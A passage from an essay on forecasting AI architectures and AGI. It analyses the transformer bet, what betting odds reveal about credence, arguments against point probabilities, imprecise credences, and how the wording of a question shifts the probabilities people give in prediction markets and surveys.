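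On a narrow reading, which excludes models with recurrent layers, the result is open. Six of the eleven models have no such layers and five do. But the bet depends on which models score best, and many of the highest scores belong to closed models, whose developers rarely publish enough for an outsider to classify them. Raschka classifies GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformers. That is a reasonable inference for that generation, but a closed lab could replace three quarters of the attention layers in a later model without disclosing the change.

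In the Latent Space interview, Frankle complained that the big laboratories had stopped sharing their work, a practice the field had taken for granted. He worried that this would slow research, but secrecy also makes his own bet harder to settle. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* will not resolve until information about the winning model's architecture is available. This protects traders from a resolution based on a guess, but the wait could be indefinite.

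Rush and Frankle could remove most of the uncertainty by announcing now how they will treat hybrids. A Manifold trader asked about Jamba, an early hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, but as of April 2026 nobody had reported an answer from either of them. Frankle is still the clear favourite, because "like" can cover many designs and Rush has so far interpreted it broadly.

### What a bet reveals

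People who like bets say that they show what someone really believes. How much they show depends on the odds. Suppose a bettor risks an amount a to win an amount b, and her credence in her own side is p. On average she gains

p × b − (1 − p) × a,

which is above zero when

p > a / (a + b).

The right-hand side is her break-even probability. In an even bet a equals b, so it is 50%. If Frankle had put up $1,000 against Rush's $1,000, we could infer that his credence in Yes was above 50%, but not whether it was 51% or 99%. If he had put up $9,000 against Rush's $1,000, we could infer that it was above 90%. We could then infer only that Rush gave No at least a 10% chance.

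To narrow down someone's credence, we need to know which odds they refuse as well as which they accept. Someone who bets Yes when the break-even probability is 80% but declines at 90% probably has a credence between the two.

Even this assumes that people bet to make money. Rush said he thought he would lose, which sounds like a credence below 50% in his own side. He may have become more pessimistic after he made the bet, but he also called it a bet on being "an optimist about the exploration process of science", because he wanted to support researchers such as Albert Gu, who had worked on S4 with a relatively small budget. So even the inference that he thought No more likely than Yes could be wrong. Refusals can mislead too, since someone might turn down a favourable bet because she dislikes gambling, doubts the other side will pay, or doesn't want to tie up the money for five years.

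The simplest remedy is for bettors to state their credences next to the bet, as Remmelt and Marcus (not the sceptic Gary Marcus) do in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt gives himself roughly a quarter chance of winning, while Marcus gives him about 4%. Any break-even point between the two would seem worthwhile to both. If Remmelt put $1,000 against $6,000, for example, the break-even point would be about 14%. Remmelt would gain $750 on average by his own credence, and Marcus would gain $720 by his. An observer who saw only those stakes would learn that one bettor's credence was above 14% and the other's was below it, but not that they differed by a factor of six.

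### When a precise question misses the disagreement

Remmelt and Marcus's bet also shows a drawback of precise terms. They found it hard to define a crash in the AI market, because many candidate measures could be triggered by something else, so they settled on the published revenues of three prominent companies. One criterion, which anyone can check, is that Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. But Marcus explains that his 4% is mostly the chance of an accident, such as fraud or internal turmoil bringing down one of the companies. Very little of it reflects sympathy for Remmelt's view that AI is a bubble. If fraud decided the bet, Remmelt would win without having been right about the market.

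The transformer wager has the same weakness. In the CS224U podcast interview, Rush was sceptical of people who credit attention with something like human intuition. He said it would be "a real coincidence" if the architecture that runs fastest on current hardware were also the smartest one. He could be right about this and still lose the bet, because the feedback loop between hardware and transformers would keep transformers dominant even if a better design existed. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

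A trader on Manifold sold out of No because they expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The trader changed sides without learning anything about how good the alternatives are. Interconnects wrote in 2023 that most reasonable people expected something to replace attention eventually, but not soon, because of the investment in infrastructure built around it. Someone with that view agrees with Rush about the science but should still bet with Frankle.

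Gao's criteria come closer to the real disagreement because they require a shift as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers, but someone has to judge how large a shift is. Questions that directly address what people care about tend to need a judge, and forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision. Questions that anyone can settle from public figures avoid this problem but tend to measure a proxy.

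Several narrow questions can do better than a single broad one. For the transformer, they might include:

- Will any model without attention layers enter the top ten of a named leaderboard by a set date?
- In the highest-ranked open-weight model on that date, what share of the layers will be attention layers, with linear attention counted separately?
- In a published comparison at equal training cost, will a design without attention match a transformer on exact retrieval from long texts?

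Rush could give the third question a high probability and the first a low one to express his view that a good alternative might exist and still not win. Frankle could answer the same questions, and the largest gap between their numbers would show where they disagree most. The second question also covers hybrids without anyone having to decide whether they are transformers.

Writing such a list takes work, and a person who doesn't want to commit can always ask for one more definition. The list also works only for designs people can already name. Rush took his side of the bet partly because he hoped someone would come up with something very new, and none of these questions describes what that would look like.

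## The case against point probabilities

Sceptics about point probabilities have in mind developments like the very new design that Rush hoped for. They doubt that anyone has evidence for a 20% chance, rather than 10% or 40%, that AGI will need an approach nobody has described yet.

### Three ways to back up a number

The best-known version of this argument in AI is about human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They imagine a forecaster who says there is an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take the forecast seriously without asking where the 80% came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three kinds of answer that could persuade a doubter.

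A forecaster can justify a probability with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, if the theory is reliable enough. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy civilisation, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. A forecaster with neither a reference class nor a reliable theory can point to her record on similar questions and ask people to trust her judgement.

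Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has any of these for extinction caused by AI. They also point out that estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants tried to persuade one another during the months-long tournament, but few changed their minds.

### From extinction to paradigms

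Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their argument to public policy, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They do not object to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts, for example when a laboratory plans its next training run. Their argument would apply to a ministry that wrote rules only for language models because it expected them to remain the route to AGI.

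Reference classes are easier to find for paradigm changes than for human extinction, because AI has changed its leading methods several times. The cases are few, and people can group them in different ways, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility of Greece leaving the eurozone, which looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. The transformer's replacement would be about as unique as a Greek exit. It is harder to find a reference class for the architecture of the first AGI, because past changes show how often a leading design loses its lead, but not which designs can reach AGI.

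The closest thing to a theory is the scaling law, an equation that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews this work. One study it cites found that how well a model predicts text varies smoothly with computing power, data and model size, with trends spanning six orders of magnitude. Extending those trends resembles extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones. But the asteroid calculation also needs a threshold, the size at which an impact becomes a catastrophe, and nobody knows how well a model must predict text to be an AGI. Without that threshold, the curve can't give a probability that language models are sufficient for AGI.

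Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument is that track records reveal little about how well a forecaster estimates small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet small probabilities affect the squared-gap score described earlier so little that it would take around a trillion forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better.

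This objection mostly doesn't apply to disputes about paradigms, which tend to involve larger probabilities. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 20% on a series of independent questions where 60% is correct, the first has about a 94% chance of being ahead after twenty questions. The objection does apply to someone who says "never", as LeCun does about LLMs, because no realistic record would show whether he should have said one in a thousand or one in a million.

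Twenty questions are hard to find. Forecasts about which architecture will lead next January can accumulate, but a forecast about the first AGI will be settled at most once. The same problem limits a reply by Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, who argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are useful even for rare and distant events, including for policy. One reason, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that they let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI. Tracking works for claims that get settled, but a good record on short-term questions is at best indirect evidence of skill at forecasting the first AGI.

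Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones, such as scores on a benchmark, is "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasting extinction, but they object to how some questions define the milestones. Over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, from which they thought policymakers could learn very little.

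A claim about which architecture will lead next year concerns a milestone of this sort, and the main problem with it is how it is worded. The argument that nobody has grounds for a number applies much better to claims about whether an architecture is sufficient for AGI or which one the first AGI will use.

### Evidence under a theory nobody has described

Philosophers of science have a more general reason to distrust these numbers. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates it with a food inspector who assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected with Salmonella if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about three in ten thousand for a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally likely,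 she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Instead, she suspects that her test strips may be contaminated, a possibility that neither of her hypotheses allowed for.

Her arithmetic was fine, but her list of hypotheses was incomplete. One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this as a way for scientists to keep an open mind, but he advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with him. People usually judge a theory's plausibility by comparing it with other theories, and they can't do this with a hypothesis whose only content is "none of the above".

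It is just as hard to say how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called this question "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future history of science.

An example with AI shows how much this matters. Let S be the claim that language models are sufficient for AGI, and let C be the claim that AGI needs something nobody has described. Ignore the rivals that people have described, and suppose a forecaster gives S 80% and C 20%. She then sees some evidence E, such as another year of steady progress by language models on long tasks. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives her new probability for C:

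P(C given E) = P(C) × P(E given C) / [P(C) × P(E given C) + P(S) × P(E given S)].

She thinks a year of progress was 80% likely if language models are sufficient. How likely was it if they aren't? They might have stalled already, which suggests a figure as low as 0.2. Or they might improve steadily for years before hitting a limit, in which case 0.9 is as reasonable. With 0.2, her probability for C falls to

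0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64) = about 6%.

With 0.9, it rises to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64) = about 22%.

So she can't tell whether the evidence counts for or against C. More evidence of the same kind widens the range of probabilities she could reach. If she sees five such years and treats each as independent evidence with the same likelihoods, her probability for C could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 31%. Even that range assumes that everybody accepts the 20% she started with.

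Statisticians have argued over how serious a problem unlisted hypotheses are. In an exchange posted on the Error Statistics blog as *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Dennis Lindley proposed giving all of them together some small probability, because the relative probabilities of the listed ones would stay the same. George Barnard answered that this probability could be anything up to 1, so the results of different experiments would no longer be comparable. A contributor quoted in the blog's *G.A. Barnard* (2015) thought a "something else" hypothesis quite workable if you can honestly tell yourself it is rather improbable.

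That condition separates the easy forecasts about AI from the hard ones. Someone forecasting which architecture will lead in three months can reasonably ignore "something else", since developers would have to invent it, train it at scale and outperform every competitor in that time. It can't be ignored in a forecast of which architecture will produce the first AGI, because many researchers consider it the most likely answer. Hassabis thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be needed.

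History also suggests that lists of hypotheses tend to be incomplete. The physicist Pierre Duhem asked in 1906 whether light had to be either particles or waves, or might be something else. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has since argued from past cases that scientists typically fail to think of serious alternatives to their best theories. In AI, a forecaster in 2016 who listed the architectures that might lead language modelling in 2020 could not have named the transformer.

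Rowbottom thinks the challenge works without any such pattern, because anyone who is confident in a theory needs a reason to believe that no serious alternative is missing from the list.

Still, the catch-all is easier to assess in AI than in physics. The evidence in the example is about language models, which researchers can examine, and C implies that these models have a limit. A sceptic who thinks that LLMs can't learn continuously can say which tasks the models should keep failing, and so how surprising a success would be, without describing the successor. This could narrow the 0.2 to 0.9 interval, but not to a single figure, because sceptics disagree about where the limit is and how soon it should become apparent.

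### Ranges instead of points

If the evidence doesn't support a single number, a forecaster can report a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this to a committee whose members each have a precise probability and together represent one person's opinion. Every member updates on new evidence in the usual way. In the example above, members who shared a starting probability of 20% for C but disagreed about the evidence would end up between 6% and 22%.

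In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against probability ranges but first gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Giving an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems silly, while a range like "10 to 80%" seems sensible. Elga also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who listed "the obsolescence of a new invention" among the matters for which there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability. A forecast about the end of the transformer fits that description rather well.

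A range can be too wide to be useful. Someone whose range is 0 to 100% can't learn from ordinary evidence, because updating every probability in that range gives the same range again. But if new evidence is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a range of 10 to 80% becomes roughly 31 to 94%.

Defenders of point probabilities object that wide ranges don't help people who have to make decisions. For the funder described earlier, the $10 million programme is worth paying for if the chance that scaling leads to AGI is above 10%. She can decide to fund it if her range is 20 to 60%, but a range of 3 to 30% includes values on both sides of her threshold. The objection is correct about such cases, but picking 15% would only hide that the evidence doesn't settle her decision. If she knows this, she can fund a smaller pilot or look for evidence that would narrow the range.

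Funding the programme does imply a probability, as noted earlier, but only a lower bound, which describes her action rather than her opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with small improvements. An extra dollar on one of two grants would decide the matter if she were exactly indifferent between them, but it may make no difference if she is undecided because she can't compare them.

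Elga's own argument is harder to answer. Let H be any uncertain claim, such as "language models are sufficient for AGI", and suppose someone who cares only about money knows that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets, A and B, guarantees a gain of $5. A person with a precise credence will always take at least one, since A is attractive whenever her credence in H is below 60% and B whenever it is above 40%. But if her credence is a range from 10 to 80%, each bet is attractive at some probabilities in the range and unattractive at others. The natural rule is that she may refuse any such bet, so she may refuse both and give up a certain $5. She could avoid this by always betting on the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she would act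 exactly as if she had a precise credence, and the rest of the range would not affect her choices.

Elga concluded that no acceptable rule for acting on probability ranges would forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found a rule that does, as he acknowledged in an erratum, although it gives odd advice in some other problems. His argument therefore doesn't show that ranges are irrational, but it does show that someone making a series of related decisions, such as a research funder, has to consider them together. If she judges each grant separately and declines whenever her committee is split, she can turn down a portfolio that would have produced a net gain either way.

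### Reasoning from a stated assumption

Another way to avoid a point probability is to assume an answer and work out what follows. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted under human direction and review, recommends using AGI forecasts this way. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A forecast of 20% also doesn't show a decision-maker whether her actions would change it, so the report favours conditional questions, such as how the forecast would change under a different investment policy.

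Shah and colleagues plan Google DeepMind's safety research on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of increasing AI capability for the foreseeable future (the "current paradigm continuation assumption"). Their evidence mostly concerns the five years to 2030. They argue that past progress came from more computing power, more data and better algorithms, that all three trends can plausibly continue at recent rates, and that they will probably keep producing more capable systems. They add that any rival paradigm would start far behind in expertise and capital, that continued progress reduces the incentive to look for one, and that they know of no mature alternative.

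They give no probability for the assumption, but they explain what happens if it is false. If progress within the paradigm stalls, many of their plans become less relevant, but so do the dangers the plans address. If a new paradigm takes over, they would have to rethink their approach, because many of the plans would no longer be appropriate. This explanation is more informative than a bare "90%" because readers learn which failure to watch for.

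The assumption is also safer than it sounds, because Shah and colleagues define the paradigm broadly, as systems that gain their abilities by applying large amounts of computing power and data to learning and search. Replacing transformers with state-space models wouldn't violate the assumption. Their examples of violations are systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human minds.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a narrower assumption in a reply to the AI researcher Dileep George. He considered only futures in which human researchers, rather than LLMs, invent a kind of AGI that doesn't involve LLMs. When a commenter wanted to discuss whether LLMs would scale to AGI, Byrnes declined because that question tends to take over every conversation. People who thought he was probably wrong about LLMs could then still discuss with him how to prepare for a different kind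 of AGI.

Byrnes and Shah et al. could both be right, even though they seem to make opposite assumptions. Each says what to do if a certain kind of AGI arrives, and a new algorithm that learns from large amounts of data would satisfy both assumptions.

The weakness of this method is that an assumption doesn't say how much effort to stake on it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers to divide between methods that work only if the current paradigm continues and methods that work only if it doesn't. Suppose also that both outcomes matter equally and that each doubling of a team adds the same amount of value. If p is the probability that the paradigm continues and s is the share of researchers who work on that case, the laboratory should choose s to maximise

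p × log(s) + (1 − p) × log(1 − s),

which is largest when s = p. At 95% it would assign five researchers to the alternative, and at 60% it would assign forty. Real returns won't follow this formula exactly, but under any similar one the best split depends on p.

Shah and colleagues write that longer-term research bets, such as applying formal methods to AI, are also worth funding, but they don't say how much funding these should get. Byrnes gave a rough figure when he defended his choice of topic. He argued that many safety researchers who don't expect his scenario still give it a probability above about 10%, which is enough to make it worth thinking through. This objection succeeds, but a rough bound like his is often enough to answer it.

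## How wording and scope change the probability

A rough bound such as "above 10%" helps only if people agree on which claim it applies to. Many forecasts about AI paradigms sound alike but differ in scope, and one rule limits how their probabilities can differ. If claim A implies claim B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B),

because whatever makes A true also makes B true, and B may be true in other ways too. A narrower claim can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it.

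### From deep learning to transformers

Transformers are one kind of deep learning, so the first AGI can't be more likely to be a transformer than to be based on deep learning. The forecasts are consistent with this. In November 2024, Barnett's Metaculus question about deep learning had a median of 95% and a mean of about 85% from 267 forecasters. Manifold's play-money market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* was at 51% on 1 February 2026 and 44% on 23 February.

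Together they imply a probability that the first AGI will be a transformer, given that it uses deep learning. Since a transformer AGI is always a deep-learning AGI, this is

P(transformer) / P(deep learning),

which is 0.44 / 0.95, or about 46%, with the later Manifold price and 0.51 / 0.95, or about 54%, with the earlier one. Using the Metaculus mean instead of the median gives about 52% to 60%.

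These results only illustrate the method, because no single person gave both numbers. The Metaculus forecasts are more than a year older than the Manifold prices, and the two crowds may have had different standards for AGI. Manifold also cancels its market if there is no AGI by 2049, so a Metaculus forecaster who expected AGI in 2080 was considering futures that Manifold traders could ignore. The Manifold price also fell seven points in 22 days, and in a small play-money market one trader can move the price that much.

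A third market, Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, stood at 31% on 7 February 2026, with eight traders. This claim isn't a narrower version of the one about the first AGI, since an AGI without a body could come first and have a different design. Its definition of a transformer is also looser and allows recurrent and convolutional layers alongside attention, which should raise the probability.

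The market resolves to No if nobody has built a robotic AGI by 2100, which pushes its price down. The market on the first AGI would be cancelled in that case. If a trader gives a 70% chance to a robotic AGI arriving by 2100, a price of 31% corresponds to a probability of 0.31 / 0.70, or about 44%, if one arrives. That equals the other market's price on 23 February, so the different rules for when there is no AGI could explain the whole difference.

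### The threshold for hybrids

Manifold's market on the first AGI counts a hybrid as a transformer only if "attention accounts for more than half of the model's inter-token mixing". It measures this by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) in the relevant layers.

In a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, all the same size, attention's share is 25%, or 100% if the recurrent layers count as linear attention.

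The threshold of one half is a choice too. Imagine a forecaster with these views about the first AGI:

| Share of mixing done by attention | Her probability |
|---|---|
| More than half | 35% |
| From a fifth to a half | 30% |
| Some, but less than a fifth | 15% |
| None | 20% |

Under Manifold's rule, her probability that the first AGI is a transformer is 35%. Her probability would be 65% if the threshold were a fifth, and 80% if any attention at all were enough. Each change broadens the claim, so her probability rises even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

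If outsiders can't determine the share, the market resolves according to how the developers describe the model. The market would therefore resolve No if a company kept its design secret and advertised a "post-transformer" system, whatever the system contained. If the AGI consists of several models, the market's creator consults credible technical sources and decides which model does most of the reasoning and planning. Traders therefore have to forecast company secrecy, marketing and the creator's judgement as well as the architecture.

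### What counts as a language model

Two Manifold markets on whether language models can reach AGI have had very different probabilities. *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* was at 74% on 7 June 2025, with 98 traders. *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* was at 19% on 9 May 2026, with 27 traders.

The 74% is for a claim about what is possible. It requires only that some architecture exists, even if nobody ever builds it, that would unambiguously count as both an LLM and an AGI, and that all the world's computing power when the market opened could train and run it. One trader thought the answer was obviously yes if "exists" covers designs nobody has made, and others pointed out that the market could hardly ever resolve to No. Another asked about a transformer that ran in a loop and worked through every possible program,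 some of which would be AGIs. The creator responded with a rule that a system taking 1,000 years to answer a question doesn't count.

The 19% is for a claim about what will happen, and its other terms are quite generous. The AGI has to reason about as well as an average adult and pass a recognised benchmark. It may use other models for images and sound as long as the language model makes the decisions. In a reply to a trader's comment on Manifold, the creator wrote that "if the core of the solution is still LLM it counts". The AGI may also use added memory, programs that evaluate the output, and software that splits a request into smaller ones.

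In the market at 74%, by contrast, a trader doubted that OpenAI's agents were unambiguously LLMs, comparing them to a car, which nobody would describe as a motor with seats. So if a language model with tools and memory became the first AGI, it could count as an LLM in one market but not in the other. The same doubt applies to reasoning models, since a sceptic may say that reinforcement learning has turned them into something other than the language models she meant.

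We can't tell how much of the 55-point gap comes from each difference in wording, because the markets also had different traders and the prices are eleven months apart. The creator of the broader market also warned that its price could be distorted because play money is worth more to traders in some futures than in others. People who expect AGI to kill everyone have little use for winnings if LLMs reach AGI soon, while people who aren't worried may prefer to bet on Yes because it would probably pay out earlier.

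Some question writers leave the definition to a vote. Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, which stood at 41% with seven traders on 2 July 2025, will use a poll to decide whether the system is an LLM. Its traders therefore have to predict how people will use the term after the system exists.

### The definition of AGI and the deadline

The definition of AGI can change the forecast date by decades. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters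 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a stricter standard, which requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date for such an AI was 2050, if it arrives before 2100.

The researchers in the Cybernews poll also answered a question about whether current methods are enough to build AGI. 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough. Anyone who believes AGI already exists should also believe that current methods are enough to build it. The percentages correspond to 23 people who said AGI exists and 20 who said current methods are enough, so at least three people broke the rule about nested claims. Perhaps they had a more capable AGI in mind when they answered the question about methods.

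A deadline has different effects on conditional and unconditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by 2030, and thinks that an AGI this early would have an 80% chance of being a language model. She gives another 40% to AGI between 2030 and 2050, with only a 30% chance that it would be a language model, because researchers would have had time to invent something else. Her probability that a language model becomes the first AGI by 2030 is

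0.20 × 0.80 = 16%,

and by 2050 it is

0.16 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 28%.

Extending the deadline raises this probability because the longer period includes the shorter one. But her probability that AGI is a language model is 80% if AGI arrives by 2030, and 0.28 / 0.60, or about 47%, if it arrives by 2050. So she could correctly say both that a later deadline makes LLM-based AGI more likely and that it makes the first AGI less likely to be an LLM.

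A forecast's verbs and adverbs also affect its probability. The Information, a technology news site, reported in an undated article that Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. The chance of OpenAI building AGI in that year could differ, because a company can announce AGI it hasn't built or build it without announcing it. The adverb "primarily" is ambiguous in claims such as "AGI will be reached primarily through language models", because it doesn't specify what to measure. If the first AGI uses a language model to propose plans and a separate world model to test them, the language model may contain most of the parameters while the world model accounts for most of the recent improvement.

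### Counting insights as large as deep learning

Forecasters sometimes avoid naming an architecture and ask how much new science AGI will require. In November 2020, readers of an online forum could enter probabilities for three possibilities:

- AGI comes from deep learning with small variations, without another insight on a similar level to deep learning.
- AGI comes from one to three more insights of that size.
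- AGI needs more than three such breakthroughs.

The author gave "GPT-N + RL + scaling" as an example of the first possibility, meaning a later GPT model with reinforcement learning and more computing power. AGI meant a single system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

The three claims are mutually exclusive, so nobody's probabilities should add up to more than 100%. They can add up to less, but the wording makes it unclear what the remainder means. If nobody ever builds AGI, then it did not come from small variations or from one to three insights. But AGI could still *need* more than three breakthroughs, and the lack of them might be why nobody built it.

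The bigger difficulty is deciding which advances are large enough to count. One commenter tried to list advances as large as deep learning. The past examples included reinforcement learning and the original mathematical model of a neuron. The possible future examples were a successor to backpropagation (the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights) and a full simulation of a brain. The commenter classed several other advances as smaller, including an elegant way to learn from several kinds of input at once, such as text and images, and a solution to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The commenter considered new ways of automatically searching for network designs borderline.

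The commenter then wanted to know whether people who expected more than three breakthroughs thought AGI needed several advances as large as a successor to backpropagation, or were counting smaller advances that the commenter wouldn't have counted. Another reader, who considered deep learning a very big deal, was surprised that so many people thought AGI needed more insights of that size. This reader's charitable explanation was that they didn't think deep learning was a big deal.

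If that is right, two people could agree on which five abilities are missing and what it would take to supply each, yet answer differently. One might count five breakthroughs, while the other counts none because none is as important as deep learning. Asking about specific advances, like those on the commenter's list, would show that they agree.

The same page had questions about whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, and a reader noticed that four of the answers were linked. Let A be the claim that AGI causes such a catastrophe, and let B be the claim that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If B and its opposite cover every case, then

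P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

The reader's intuitive probability for A given not B was about 41%, but the other three answers implied 47.6%, so the reader decided to enter the calculated figure. Someone else objected that there was no reason to favor that figure, because this method always changes whichever answer comes last. They suggested adjusting all four answers until they were consistent and as close as possible to what the reader believed.

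Checking for consistency exposed vague wording as well as incoherent beliefs. A third reader challenged the formula itself, because AI might kill everyone before the economy had doubled at either speed, and neither conditional question covers that case. The original questions were also about when world GDP *growth* doubles, which happens whenever growth rises from 0.5% to 1% a year. The author added corrected versions but left the old ones up because people had already answered them.

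### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Those inconsistencies fit a pattern that psychologists know well. People respond to the description of an event, and a more detailed description of the same event often gets a higher probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out a theory of this in *Support Theory* (1994). Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

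s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Unpacking a description, or breaking it into its parts, tends to raise the total support, because people notice possibilities they had overlooked or give them more weight.

In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. One group put natural causes at 58% on average. Other people estimated the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same deaths.

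Unpacking the claim "AGI needs a new paradigm" into examples may raise its judged probability. Suppose this claim and "current methods are enough" each have 3 units of support, so the judged probability of a new paradigm is 50%. If the question instead lists "world models, systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic, brain-inspired designs, or any other new paradigm", and the examples raise the support to 4.5 units, the probability becomes 4.5 / 7.5, or 60%. The units are invented, but the experiment on causes of death gives reason to expect a change in this direction. Unpacking "current methods" into reinforcement learning, longer context and better tools would lower the judged probability of a new paradigm.

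People also give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using lists of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw a full list gave about 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a list with several of those causes removed, which should have raised "all other problems" to about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Respondents to a poll that lists two rivals to the language model and "other" may give "other" too little probability for the same reason.

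Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied how the number of options affects the answers in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among whatever options the questioner provides. Their explanation is that people start from equal probabilities and don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. In a simple version of this idea, with n options and a weight w on the equal split, the reported probability is

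w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief.

Suppose someone believes, after reflection, that there is a 10% chance the first AGI won't use neural networks, and w is 0.3. If the options are "neural networks" and "something else", she reports 0.15 + 0.07, or 22%, for "something else". If the questioner splits neural networks into four types and keeps "something else" as the fifth option, she reports 0.06 + 0.07, or 13%. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but Fox and Clemen found it even in leading experts on decision analysis. AI researchers probably show it too when they forecast a paradigm that doesn't exist yet.

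Manifold's *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* shows how the options frame an issue. (ML is machine learning.) On 9 May 2026, with nine traders, the prices were:

| Answer | Price |
|---|---|
| Yes, transformers scale the best | 7% |
| No, but transformers are still key and the breakthroughs build on them | 50% |
| No, but the new technology is still a large foundation model | 5% |
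| No, a paradigm shift is needed | 38% |

These prices are far from 25% each, so the traders weren't just dividing the probability evenly among the outcomes. But the headline figure depends on how a reader groups them. Transformers have a 7% chance of being the last technology needed and a 57% chance of being either that or a key part of what follows. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as the market's forecast for transformers.

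The market quotes Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology. It contrasts him with Hassabis, who expects one or two more breakthroughs but considers large foundation models a key component of the final system. If the only options were Yes and No, Hassabis would have to choose No, the same answer as people who consider language models a dead end.

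### The same future, decades apart

In surveys of AI researchers, a broad claim has come out less probable than a narrow one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others forecast the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later.

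An occupation is a set of tasks. If machines can do every task by 2047, they can do every occupation by then, so the claim about occupations should be at least as probable for any given year. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual researcher was necessarily inconsistent. But random groups of this size shouldn't differ by 69 years unless the wording affected their answers.

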